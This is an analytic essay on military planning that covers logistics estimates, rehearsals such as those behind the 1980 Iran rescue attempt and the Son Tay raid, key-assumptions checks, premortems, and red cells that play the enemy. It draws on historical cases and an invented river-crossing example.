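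Britain's main mobile reserve had not fired a shot. The invaders lost because their plan needed the same barges to cross repeatedly, and every barge sunk on one crossing was unavailable for later ones. A fleet that loses a quarter of its remaining vessels on each crossing has 42% left after three.

The German and British players and umpires agreed that a real invasion would probably have ended the same way. Their agreement is some evidence, since many of them had fought in the war, but the losses at sea still depended on the umpires' judgements and on a starting assumption that the Luftwaffe had not won control of the air. A more generous umpire might have let the Calais convoy through, but the Germans would still have had to find barges for the next one.

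### Nifty Nugget

In October 1978 the United States tested whether it could move an army to Europe in time to fight the Soviet Union. The test, Nifty Nugget, was an exercise rather than a wargame. NBR's *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness* describes 21 days of simulated mobilization by headquarters staff and leaders, without troops, alongside a parallel exercise for civilian agencies. The staffs had to carry out their existing plans on paper, which meant finding actual ships, aircraft and units.

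The plans failed in the exercise. USTRANSCOM, the command that now runs American military transport, reports that analysts counted 400,000 notional casualties and that between 200,000 and 500,000 trained troops would not have reached the war on time. *The Power Projection Shortfall*, a 1988 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the troops in Europe running out of artillery shells and tank rounds while their supplies were still at sea or in American ports. Each service had a plan for its own movements, but this was the first full-scale simulated mobilization in thirty years, so the services had had little chance to find out whether their plans worked together.

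The exercise's two main recommendations were that the transport agencies should report directly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, and that one manager should be responsible for deployment. The Joint Chiefs set up a Joint Deployment Agency in 1979 to be that manager. The agency was supposed to integrate everyone's procedures but lacked the authority to do it properly, and in 1987 the government created USTRANSCOM, a full military command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983) also credits the exercise with the return of draft registration, more attention to airlift and sealift, and a mobilization exercise every two years.

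According to the same article, two events in 1979, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the seizure of American hostages in Iran, added to the pressure for reform. It is hard to know how much would have changed without them. But Nifty Nugget had already shown the reformers a specific fault to fix, which was that nobody was in charge of deployment. A general warning that the country was unready would not have revealed that fault to the Joint Chiefs.

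### Russian trucks before and after February 2022

Western wargames of the 2010s tended to show Russia overrunning the Baltic states in about three days. In *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, November 2021), Alex Vershinin, a US Army lieutenant colonel who had worked on logistics experiments, examined whether Russian trucks could keep up with such an advance. He concluded that the Russian army could win the battles but not in a single push, because it would have to pause for supply more than about 90 miles (145 km) from its depots.

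Vershinin called his method "simple beer math". A truck travels at 45 mph and takes an hour to load and an hour to unload. In a 12-hour working day it can make three trips to a unit 45 miles away, two trips at 90 miles and one at 180. An army with just enough trucks to supply a unit 45 miles away therefore loses a third of its deliveries at 90 miles and two-thirds at 180. This is the formula above, except that he rounds down to whole trips. Without rounding, each truck averages 1.2 trips a day at 180 miles, and the loss is 60%.

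On paper, each Russian army (a formation of several divisions or brigades) had a support brigade with 150 general cargo trucks, 50 trailers and 260 specialised trucks. An army also had 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and each takes a whole truckload of rockets to reload. Replacing the rockets from a single volley could take up about half of the brigade's dry-cargo capacity. Russia accepted this because its forces relied on trains. Ti (2022) likewise finds that Russian formations moved supplies by rail and fuel by pipeline, and had markedly fewer trucks than their Western equivalents.

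Vershinin's calculation is weakest on demand. He worked out the demand for the rocket volley but never totalled the army's other needs, which he admitted were harder to estimate, so the 90-mile limit is partly a judgement. His assumed average speed of 45 mph is also generous. At 25 mph, trucks could make two trips a day only out to 50 miles, instead of 90. In the blog post *Gap Week* (December 2021), a historian thought Vershinin's article made a valid point about the enemy's supply problems but was not sure he would "bet the Baltic entirely" on it.

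Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In March, The Bulwark's *Russia's Logistical Nightmare Will Keep Getting Worse* cited the historian Phillips O'Brien's observation that only one Russian advance, from Sumy towards Kyiv, had gone much further than 140 km. The Russians withdrew from the Kyiv region after about four weeks of fighting.

This fits Vershinin's limit well, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks. The other force attacking Kyiv, which came from Belarus, failed without going much past 140 km, so distance from its depots cannot fully explain the failure. Ukrainian resistance could have stopped it at the same point. Ukraine's railways also use the Russian gauge, which should have made supply easier there than in Poland, where Vershinin expected the worst trouble. The Sumy advance also shows an army can go past its limit for a time.

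Russian planners presumably knew more about their trucks than Vershinin did, but they still attacked. He was writing for NATO, and he advised watching supply dumps and logistics units on Ukraine's border instead of counting combat units, because the size of the dumps would show how far the Russians meant to go. But an army that expects to win in a few days may not build dumps for a longer war.

### When the planners were too cautious

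Supply officers can also be wrong in the other direction. For the invasion of Normandy in June 1944, Allied planners assumed that the Germans would make a stand at the River Seine. They expected their own armies to reach the river on day 90 and then pause for at least a month. They thought they could support twelve American divisions at the Seine on day 90, but could not support them in an attack beyond it until day 120.

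After the German army in Normandy collapsed in August, the Allies kept advancing. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that on day 90 the supply organisation was supporting sixteen divisions 150 miles beyond the Seine. By 12 September the armies had reached the line planned for day 350. Ruppenthal, in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy*, calculates that they had covered 260 days of the planned advance in 19 days.

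The official history rejects the idea that the estimates had been far too conservative. The sixteen divisions were not getting full support. In mid-September the First Army was receiving about 3,300 tons a day and the Third Army 2,500, roughly half of what they required. To deliver even that, the Americans had taken the trucks from three newly arrived divisions, which could then no longer move. They had also pulled trucks out of the ports, where over a hundred ships were waiting to unload, and neglected maintenance and the replacement of equipment. The Red Ball Express, an emergency truck route, had 5,958 vehicles operating on 29 August. According to HistoryNet, they carried 12,342 tons that day, about two tons per vehicle, and never matched that total in the next fourteen weeks.

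This defends the planners' arithmetic well, but their plan less well. They had calculated what the supply system could deliver steadily and at full scale. In August the commanders needed to know what it could deliver for three weeks if they neglected everything else. If the commanders had treated the Seine as a fixed limit, they would have given a beaten enemy a month to recover.

Estimates like these are most likely to be too cautious when the enemy is running away, because the pursuers then burn fuel but fire little ammunition. They can also be too cautious when other units have trucks to spare, or when several people have each added a margin of safety. In the invented example, suppose that one officer raises the force's needs by 20% to be safe, and another assumes that 60% of the trucks will be available instead of 75%. Each choice is defensible, but together they cut the limit from 150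 km to 83 km. In *Sustainment Improvisation*, Wehner (1987) studies how improvisation expanded what was possible in the Red Ball Express, the airlift from India to China, and the supply of armies across open beaches. Van Creveld goes further and questions the value of detailed military planning itself, as the historian John Lynn notes. Lynn thinks that van Creveld probably distorts some of his conclusions by leaving out naval warfare and American experience.

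Improvisation did little to overcome the limits set by ports and distance. Early in September Field Marshal Montgomery proposed a rapid thrust to Berlin, and the supply staff at Allied headquarters calculated that it would need the equivalent of 489 truck companies. There were 347. Aircraft could replace 60 companies, and stripping other divisions of their transport could yield another 181, so on paper there was enough. Ten American divisions would have been immobilized without trucks, and twelve more would have stayed inactive, so that one American corps of three divisions could reach Berlin on reduced supplies. The staff concluded that the thrust was possible, assuming that by 15 September the Allies would be on the Rhine and unloading 1,500 tons a day at Antwerp. Neither condition was met, and late that month planners thought that Antwerp might not open before November.

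The Berlin study is more useful to a commander than a plain yes or no because it states what he would have to give up for the advance and what conditions would have to be met first. A staff could treat the invented force the same way. At 250 km, its trucks can deliver 1,000 tons a day, 500 less than it needs. With 3,000 tons in reserve, the force can stay there for six days. To stay longer, it needs another 200 trucks, and the staff should be able to tell the commander which unit would have to give them up.

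## Rehearsals and checks on assumptions

After a commander chooses a plan, the people who will carry it out still have to learn how their parts fit together, and armies use rehearsals to teach them. Without one, an infantry commander may know his own orders by heart but never have read the engineers'. A rehearsal takes the plan's assumptions as given, however, so the staff needs another way to test them.

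### From the back-brief to the full-dress rehearsal

US Army doctrine sorts rehearsals by purpose. *Rehearsals*, a guide for aviation units that refers readers to the Army manual FM 6-0, lists five types:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confirmation brief | A subordinate repeats the order in his own words soon after receiving it |
| Back-brief | He returns with his own plan and explains how he means to do the job |
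| Combined arms rehearsal | The commanders of infantry, tanks, artillery, engineers and other units fit their plans together |
| Support rehearsal | The people responsible for one kind of support, such as supply or medical evacuation, do the same |
| Battle drill or standard-procedure rehearsal | Crews practise a task they must do without discussion, such as clearing a lane through a minefield |

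The U.S. Army describes six rehearsal techniques. The simplest are talking through the plan over the radio network and walking through it on a map, a sketch map or a terrain model. A reduced-force rehearsal uses the leaders and some of their soldiers, and a full-dress rehearsal uses everyone, with their equipment. The larger rehearsals find more faults but take more time, fuel and land. Some are more likely to reveal the plan to the enemy, as Armchair General points out.

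Units in a hurry often settle for the least demanding kind of rehearsal. In 1991, *Types of Rehearsals* reported that 38% of task forces at the US Army's combat training centres used only back-briefs. A back-brief shows whether one officer has understood his task, but it can miss a clash between his timings and a neighbouring unit's. Fawley (2025), in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, calls the combined arms rehearsal the most important part of preparing an operation. His regiment, the 11th Armored Cavalry, holds more than 24 of them a year and relies on them to make up for incomplete or rushed orders. This assessment is an experienced officer's opinion, and he offers no comparison with units that skipped the rehearsal.

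### Walking through the river crossing

In a rehearsal-of-concept drill, commanders walk through the plan on a terrain model. Blue's officers could hold one in a barn the evening before they cross the river, using blue tape for the water, string for the mill road and a crate for the ridge. Each commander stands where his unit will be. When an officer calls out a time, each commander says where he is, what will trigger his next move and what he needs from the others, then walks to his next position.

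At a rehearsal, the infantry commander says he will be at the mill at 5 a.m. and will launch his boats when artillery smoke covers the far bank. He needs the smoke to last until 5.30. The artillery commander had planned for twenty minutes of smoke, so he agrees to collect more shells that night.

At 10.50 the tank commander is in the wood beside the road. He will move when the bridge is ready, and he expects the bridging company to radio him. The company's captain, on loan from the division, doesn't have the tank battalion's frequency. He had meant to tell the brigade's engineer officer when the bridge was ready, but that officer had assumed the tank crews would be watching it.

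At 11 the medical officer says that his ambulances will be bringing wounded infantry back across the bridge. The tank column crossing in the other direction is 6 km long and will take 36 minutes at 10 km/h. The officers agree to leave a gap after the first 60 vehicles, which cuts the longest wait for an ambulance to about 18 minutes.

Each of these plans made sense on its own. The faults were in the timing, the handover between the engineers and the tanks, and the use of one bridge by two units. The drill finds such faults only if the right people come and talk to each other. *Rehearsals* warns against letting the event turn into a briefing for the commander. Around 2000, observers of US brigades in training found that supply and medical support were routinely covered in separate rehearsals, which combat commanders rarely attended. Some ambulance crews went into the fight without working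 radios. If Blue's medical officer had been at a different meeting, nobody would have brought up the ambulances.

In a rehearsal on a terrain model, a tank battalion moves as soon as its commander takes a step, so problems such as a flat battery or a muddy approach to the bridge don't show up. Finding those takes a full-dress rehearsal. An intelligence officer can walk through the enemy's expected moves, but he does this to help the others practise and isn't trying to beat them. The rehearsal also takes the plan's assumptions as given. If the plan assumes that the division will release the bridging company at 8 a.m., the rehearsal cannot show whether it will.

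### The 1980 hostage rescue

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. Eight helicopters took off at night from the aircraft carrier Nimitz for Desert One, a strip of desert nearly 600 nautical miles away. C-130 transport aircraft were to meet them there with fuel and the assault force. The commanders had decided that the mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue from there.

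One crew landed early after a warning of rotor blade failure and abandoned their helicopter. The others flew into large clouds of dust, where a second helicopter lost several instruments and turned back. A third reached Desert One with a failed hydraulic pump. That left five working helicopters, and the force commander called off the mission with the President's agreement. During the withdrawal, a helicopter collided with a C-130, killing eight men.

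The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report after the admiral who chaired its six-officer panel, found that the force had never held a full-dress rehearsal. Units had trained at widely separated places, and the helicopter and C-130 crews did not always meet to brief or review an exercise. The last refuelling practice, in mid-April, used four helicopters and either one or two C-130s (the report gives both figures).

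On the night, the site held more C-130s than the crews had practised with. Engine noise made it difficult to communicate by speech or radio. The officer in charge had no fixed command post, and some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders. The panel thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed these weaknesses in time to fix them.

The panel did not think better control at Desert One would have changed the outcome. In a comment published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, one critic objected that the panel's report understated the problem of control, which the critic linked to the missing rehearsal. The panel seems right about the decision to abort, since too few helicopters had arrived in working order. The objection is stronger for the collision, which happened while crews were moving helicopters around a dark, crowded site.

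According to the panel, the direct causes of the abort were poor visibility and more helicopter failures than the planners expected. They had chosen eight helicopters based on experienced pilots' judgement and 18 months of fleet statistics. To see how much depended on the reliability they assumed, suppose that each helicopter independently has the same chance of reaching Desert One fit to continue, and that the mission needs six.

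| Chance for each helicopter | Chance of at least six from 8 | Chance of at least six from 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | over 99% |
| 75% | 68% | 97% |
| 62.5% (five out of eight, as on the night) | 37% | 81% |

Eight helicopters were plenty if each was 90% reliable, but at 75% reliability the mission had about a one-in-three chance of ending at Desert One. The panel thought that a planner free of other constraints would have asked for at least ten, and that secrecy was the only obstacle to launching eleven. The table overstates the value of the extra three, though, because dust affects every helicopter on the route at once.

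The planners had a table in the plan's weather annex that showed how often the dust occurred, by place and month. For secrecy, however, the weather team had no direct contact with the pilots. An intelligence officer carried the forecasts to them, and the pilots told the panel that they had not been warned about the dust. The pilot who turned back did so a few minutes before he would have flown out of it. He later said he would have continued if he had known the air was clear at Desert One.

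Secrecy also kept outsiders from reviewing the plan, so the planners in effect criticised their own work. As far as the panel could tell, nobody ever published a final written version. The panel recommended a standing group of experienced officers to review such plans. It admitted that every extra person would have raised the risk of a leak, and that the plan had not leaked.

### Son Tay

LeRoy Manor, a member of the panel, had commanded a much better rehearsed rescue. In November 1970 an American force raided Son Tay, a prison camp about 30 miles west of Hanoi, to free prisoners of war. The Joint Contingency Task Force's *Training Plan* set aside the second half of August for choosing people and aircraft and for preliminary flying. In early September the aircrews would practise flying in formation while the troops built a mock-up of the camp. From 16 September to 13 October the aircrews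 and troops would practise together, including complete runs of the mission.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018) describes the mock-up as full-sized, with cloth walls stretched between posts. The flying was as hard as the assault, because the helicopters could not find the camp in the dark by themselves and followed a transport aircraft that had to fly only 10 knots above its stalling speed. The U.S. Marine Corps counts 170 rehearsals, more than 280 sorties and 790 flight hours, although many of the rehearsals covered only part of the mission.

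On the night of the raid, the helicopter carrying the ground commander and 22 of his men landed at the wrong compound, 400 metres away, where they ran into more than 100 enemy troops. The rest of the force began the assault without them, and the commander's group rejoined it within minutes. In his after-action report, which Oettinger quotes, Manor wrote that each man had known his task under each contingency. The raiders were on the ground for 29 minutes; the plan had called for 30. Their injuries were a broken ankle and a minor bullet wound.

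Manor's force trained together and still kept its target secret. Most of the raiders did not learn the target until the evening of the raid, and many helicopter crews had thought they were going to Cuba. The 1980 planners had less freedom, because from mid-December they had to be ready to go at short notice and their plan kept changing. Even so, Son Tay is good evidence that a force can rehearse fully and keep its mission secret.

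McRaven (1993), a US Navy officer, studied raids from the German attack on the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael in 1940 onwards. He made repetition one of his six principles of special operations, arguing that realistic practice reduces friction. He drew the principles mostly from successful raids, so we cannot tell from them how often well-rehearsed raids fail.

There were no prisoners at Son Tay. The North Vietnamese had moved them in mid-July, and Barnett (2015) notes that the Joint Chiefs approved the concept of the raid at just that time. The camp was empty before the training began, and rehearsals in Florida could not have revealed that.

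American leaders had reason to doubt that the prisoners were still at Son Tay. A source inside North Vietnam had reported that they were gone, but reconnaissance flights in early November showed new activity at the camp. On the morning of 20 November, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency brought the chairman of the Joint Chiefs two equally large stacks of evidence, one that the prisoners had moved and one that they were still there. The raid went ahead that night. Amidon (2005), in *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue*, blames the decision on a group whose members had talked each other into agreeing. The decision may still have been defensible, since even a chance of freeing about 70 prisoners was worth considerable risk.

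### What must be true

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for intelligence analysts, includes a method called the key-assumptions check. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, had earlier called the assumptions an argument rests on its "linchpins". According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), he insisted that analysts spell them out.

The check starts with a written judgement. The group then lists everything that must be true for the judgement to hold, including unstated beliefs. For each one, they ask why they believe it and under what conditions it would fail. They drop any that the judgement doesn't depend on and mark the weak ones among the rest. A planning staff can add a last step, choosing what to watch for as early signs that an assumption is failing.

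The primer's example is the hunt for a sniper who killed people around Washington in October 2002. The working assumption was that the sniper was a white man who acted alone and drove a white van. The primer suggests that ruling out women carried little risk, but ruling out suspects who were not white carried more. The police eventually arrested two black men in a blue car. The CIA wrote the example after the arrests, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

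At the river, Blue's judgement might be that the tanks can start crossing at 11 a.m. The reasons in this table are invented.

| What must be true | Why the staff believes it | When it would fail | Strength | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The division releases the bridging company at 8 | The division's order says so | The other brigade's crossing runs late | Weak | How many of its vehicles are across by 6 |
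| The bridge trucks average 20 km/h | They managed it last week | Heavy rain, or civilians on the road | Fair | A scout's report on the road at dawn |
| The river banks can support a bridge | An engineer inspected them yesterday | The river rises | Strong | The water level against a marked post |
| The infantry keep Red away from the bridge site | The wargame's rules gave them a two-in-three chance | Red's tanks attack in strength | Weak | Tanks moving south towards the mill |

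If someone had also listed "all the tanks start", the staff could drop it, because the crossing can begin without a few of them. To check the assumption in the first row, they can send an officer to the other brigade's crossing and decide beforehand how far behind schedule it must be at 6 a.m. for them to call the division. Otherwise, they will learn of the delay only when the bridge trucks fail to arrive at 9.

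For the two rescues, listing the assumptions would have been the least useful part of the check. The Son Tay planners already knew that the prisoners had to be there, and the 1980 planners knew that their pilots needed clear air and required a forecast of it before take-off. Both groups could have gained more by marking these assumptions as weak and agreeing in advance on the evidence that would stop the mission. In 1980, a weather aircraft sent ahead along the helicopters' route, which the panel suggested, could have supplied that evidence.

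### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a quicker exercise in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader tells the team that the plan has been carried out and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein's main argument is that people hold back doubts about a plan their colleagues have worked hard on, and that a premortem makes the person who finds a serious flaw look clever instead of disloyal.

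Klein also wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. He cited *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who called this "prospective hindsight". The paper supports a narrower claim. The researchers asked participants to explain events set in the past or the future and described as certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was described as certain, but setting it in the past made little difference. The researchers did not measure whether the reasons were correct, and a longer list may just contain more wrong ones.

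This suggests that the leader of a premortem should say firmly that the plan failed, rather than ask "What might go wrong?", which leaves the outcome open. Adding a date does not help much.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some used a premortem, some used other methods such as listing pros and cons, and a control group used none. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. This reduction is useful if planners are usually overconfident, which is plausible. But the experiment did not establish how much confidence the plan deserved, so it cannot show that the people who lost the most confidence judged the plan most accurately.

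### Do these techniques improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies call such methods structured analytic techniques, and analysts used them for years before anyone did much to test them. In 2016, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* examined a limited sample of intelligence publications. Only a minority used the techniques, but those that did covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others. Some of them, however, did not show readers the key assumptions or the logic behind the technique.

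This is weak evidence that the techniques help. Analysts who choose a structured technique may already be more careful, or may have been given questions with more possible outcomes. Analysts can also consider more outcomes without being right about which will happen. RAND called for larger reviews and controlled experiments.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, gave two reasons why the techniques might do harm. The first is that biases come in opposite pairs, but everyone is given the same technique. A technique that makes overconfident analysts doubt themselves will push cautious ones further into underconfidence. A staff planning the river crossing that has just learned to distrust assumptions might cancel a crossing that would have worked.

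Their second reason is noise, meaning variation between judgements that ought to agree. A technique that splits one judgement into many small ones gives analysts more places to be inconsistent. In the table above, one officer might rate the road "fair" and another "weak" on the same facts. They won't see this disagreement unless they fill in the table separately and compare.

The best-known experiments concern a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts draw up a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, mark which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a test of the technique on 50 intelligence analysts. One group had just been trained in the technique and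 used it, while the other worked however they liked. Both groups judged the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, a problem for which the researchers could calculate the right answer.

The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. In a related paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that the trained analysts had not followed all the steps, and that evidence on whether the technique reduced bias was mixed. The training could therefore be partly at fault. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared the technique with one based on Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and found that neither improved accuracy.

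Correcting the estimates afterward with simple arithmetic worked much better. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%. A staff could do something similar with the bridging company. If an officer gives a 60% chance that it arrives on time, 40% that it arrives late and 20% that it never comes, the total is 120%. Dividing each number by 1.2 gives 50%, 33% and 17%. If several officers do this separately, the staff can average their answers. Averaging will not help if they all rely on the same mistaken report, and it cannot add a possibility that nobody listed.

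None of these experiments tested the key-assumptions check or a military rehearsal. Researchers could test the check directly by giving forty staffs the same plan with five hidden faults. Half the staffs would use the check, while the other half would spend the same time reviewing the plan in their usual way. The researchers would then count the faults each staff found and the sound parts of the plan it needlessly changed.

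## Red cells and the thinking enemy

Staffs use a red cell, a group that thinks and acts as the adversary and tries to make the plan fail, because an opponent may deliberately cause a failure that is unlikely to happen by chance. Blue's staff rated "the river banks can support a bridge" as a strong assumption. The assumption would fail if the river rose, but the staff thought only of rain. A Red commander would look for a way to raise the river himself. If there is a reservoir upstream, he can open its sluices just as the bridge trucks reach the mill.

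The officer who wrote the plan is a poor choice to play Red. If he knows that Blue's tanks will wait in a wood, for example, he must either shell the wood, which proves nothing, or guess what he would have done without knowing. He is also prone to mirror-imaging, assuming that the enemy shares his aims and sense of risk. If he would never flood farmland to delay a brigade, he may not consider doing it as Red. He is also attached to his plan, which he built to deal with the enemy moves he had thought of, and those are the moves that come to mind when he changes sides.

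A colleague who plays the enemy is less attached to the plan than its author is, but may have more to lose by defeating it. An intelligence officer who plays the enemy well may defeat the plan of a commander who has a say in his next promotion.

Alfred von Schlieffen's games show the risk of letting a plan's author run its tests. *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) reports that in 1897 Schlieffen began rehearsing an invasion of France through Belgium, and that these games routinely ended with the French army encircled. None of them considered the political consequences of marching through a neutral country, which in 1914 gave Britain its stated reason for entering the war. But Schlieffen also used his games to teach officers his ideas, and a French victory would have made a game less suitable for that purpose.

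### What a red cell needs

Several other jobs resemble a red cell's. A training opposing force is a real unit that plays the enemy in exercises, as the 11th Armored Cavalry does at the National Training Center. It gives every visiting brigade a hard fight, whatever the brigade's plan. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal in discussion but commands nothing. Red teaming is the broadest term and covers any independent challenge to an organisation's plans or defences, including by hackers hired to break into a company's own network. A red cell, by contrast, makes moves against one plan, and whether it finds weaknesses depends mostly on how the staff sets it up.

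Red needs objectives of its own. If the control cell tells Red only to stop Blue at the mill, Red's tanks will attack there every time. A real commander might care more about keeping his only tank battalion intact, so he might give up the ridge and shell the bridge from a distance. Without its own objectives, Red becomes an obstacle, and Blue learns nothing about what the enemy might settle for or give up.

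Red also has to be free to depart from the enemy's doctrine, within the limits of the enemy's trucks, fuel and roads. Otherwise Blue only practises against what the doctrine prescribes. In the winter of 1938–39 Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, ran a game on attacking Atlantic convoys. According to Vego, neither side had any restrictions, and the officer in charge of the convoys could route them anywhere in the ocean. The game suggested that Dönitz could not control whole operations from a headquarters ashore, and that the U-boats Germany had or planned could inflict only "a few pinpricks" on merchant shipping over the next few years. He changed his command arrangements and had some submarines under construction fitted with extra communications equipment. The second finding was easier for him to accept, since he also used that winter's exercise to argue for at least 300 boats.

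Red and Blue must each keep their plans from the other. If Red has read Blue's orders, Blue can dismiss any defeat as cheating. The US Army's guide suggests that the leader of a staff wargame hear Red's plan beforehand, but Blue then gets no practice at being surprised.

A red cell's findings must then reach someone who can change the plan. If the findings go through the officers who wrote the plan, those officers can soften them. A decision-maker who does receive the findings may still reject them. In June 1938 General Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's general staff, concluded that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring in France and Britain and end in catastrophe. Hitler answered that the armed forces existed to carry out the missions he gave them, not to discuss them, and Beck resigned in August. Beck was also wrong about that year, because Britain and France gave way at Munich,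 so a decision-maker who listens to Red still has to judge whether Red is right.

Finally, Red must be allowed to win. German game directors were not supposed to correct the players' decisions, because players who felt that only the director could decide would become indecisive and lose interest. When the control cell reverses Red's successes, as it did to Paul Van Riper's Red force in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the game also produces the result that the planners had assumed. People who were not in the room may then mistakenly believe that the game tested the plan.

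These conditions come from cases and from reasoning about incentives, and no controlled trial has shown which matters most.

### The colonel who played the French

After Poland fell in 1939, Hitler demanded an immediate attack on France, and his generals balked. They faced a battle in central Belgium that the French expected and were ready for, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000). The alternative was to send the main force through the Ardennes, the wooded hills further south, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Its success depended on what the Allies did. If they kept strong reserves behind the Ardennes, or quickly turned their armies round, the German columns could be stuck on narrow roads with an enemy in front of them.

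The general staff gamed this plan for several days between Christmas and New Year. Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, the deputy chief of staff, directed the game. A general staff officer played Blue, the German side, and Colonel Ulrich Liss played Red. Liss headed Foreign Armies West, the intelligence department that studied the French and British, and he was told to decide as an enemy commander would. Stülpnagel evaluated the lessons and reported them to Halder, the army's chief of staff.

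Liss had most of what a red cell needs. He had spent years mastering French and British doctrine, someone else commanded Blue, and only one officer separated him from Halder in the chain of command. However, the game stopped and started, and each new phase began from a situation that seemed probable at the time, so it could not follow the effects of an unusual Red move to the end.

According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, May gives Liss great credit for correctly judging how the Allies would react. The reviewer, Richard DiNardo, notes that this fits poorly with May's advice that policymakers discount area experts, since Liss was right because he was one. In May 1940 the Allies advanced into Belgium and were slow to see where the main attack was coming. The Germans attacked across the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel about a week later.

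How much the game changed the plan is harder to establish. Vego writes that it showed "the compelling effectiveness" of a thrust through the Ardennes, but his source is a 1965 article by Liss himself. Other historians emphasize General Erich von Manstein and Hitler. Melvin describes how Manstein pressed his version of the plan so hard that he displeased both Halder and the army's commander-in-chief. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design*, which draws on the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, says that Hitler's intervention secured Manstein's plan against Halder's early opposition. In January, moreover, a German aircraft carrying part of the old plan had come down in Belgium. Manstein still needed Hitler's support in February, so the Christmas game had not settled the matter.

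The game gave sceptical staff officers a reasoned forecast of the enemy's moves, which probably made a risky idea easier for them to accept. That contribution was useful but not decisive for the campaign. The French were also unusually easy to predict. As The New York Review of Books points out, their strategy presumed that any fighting would take place in Belgium or further east. An expert playing an enemy who hides his intentions better, or has not yet formed any, should expect to do worse than Liss.

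Liss's honest play also favoured the plan. A red cell that always wins is as uninformative as one that always loses, because the commander can predict its report before the game starts.

### Pretending to disagree

Appointing a devil's advocate takes much less effort than organising a red cell. The Catholic Church appointed one in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and abolished the traditional post in 1983. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing this role had the same effect as sincere disagreement, and describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

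In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, in steps of $75,000, and pretests had shown that participants would favour a low figure. Each participant's screen showed arguments that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups everybody appeared to favour a low award. In others, one person argued for a high one, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

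Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate worked better if people knew what she really believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. When she played devil's advocate, the others knew she agreed with her assigned position, knew she disagreed with it, or had no sign of her own view. What they knew about her view made no difference. They proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when she dissented without having been assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing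 a part because they can't persuade her to change her mind.

These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, not whether the group reached a better decision, and a typed script leaves out most of what happens in a planning room. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) provides some evidence in favor of assigned critics. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives, and they persisted less with a losing one when the members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore help a group that already disagrees, but that does not help a unanimous staff.

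Nemeth extends her doubts to red teams, because their members are playing a role too. This seems right for a team that only writes critiques. But a red cell in a wargame does not need to persuade anyone during play, an advantage she does not discuss. If Red opens the sluices and the umpire rules that the bridge washes away, Blue has lost its bridge whether or not the Red player sincerely doubts the plan. Sincerity matters more in the review afterwards, when Blue can say that Red was only trying to be clever. A staff can reduce that risk by recruiting Red from officers who already think the plan is weak.

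### What would never occur to you

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games for American officials, pointed out that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. This seriously limits assumption checks and premortems, which rely on what the staff can think of. Schelling's remedy was to have another person play the opponent, because that person can make moves Blue has not thought of.

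Red has the same limitation, however. Suppose that an officer with the same training as Blue's planners has a 1% chance of thinking of the reservoir, while a civilian water engineer has a 20% chance. If ten such officers think separately, the chance that at least one of them gets there is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

The engineer alone is twice as likely to find it as all ten officers, and five engineers would find it about two times in three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why adding more people from the same staff college helps so little. It is hard to know which outsider to invite, since a staff that knew it needed a water engineer would already have thought of the reservoir.

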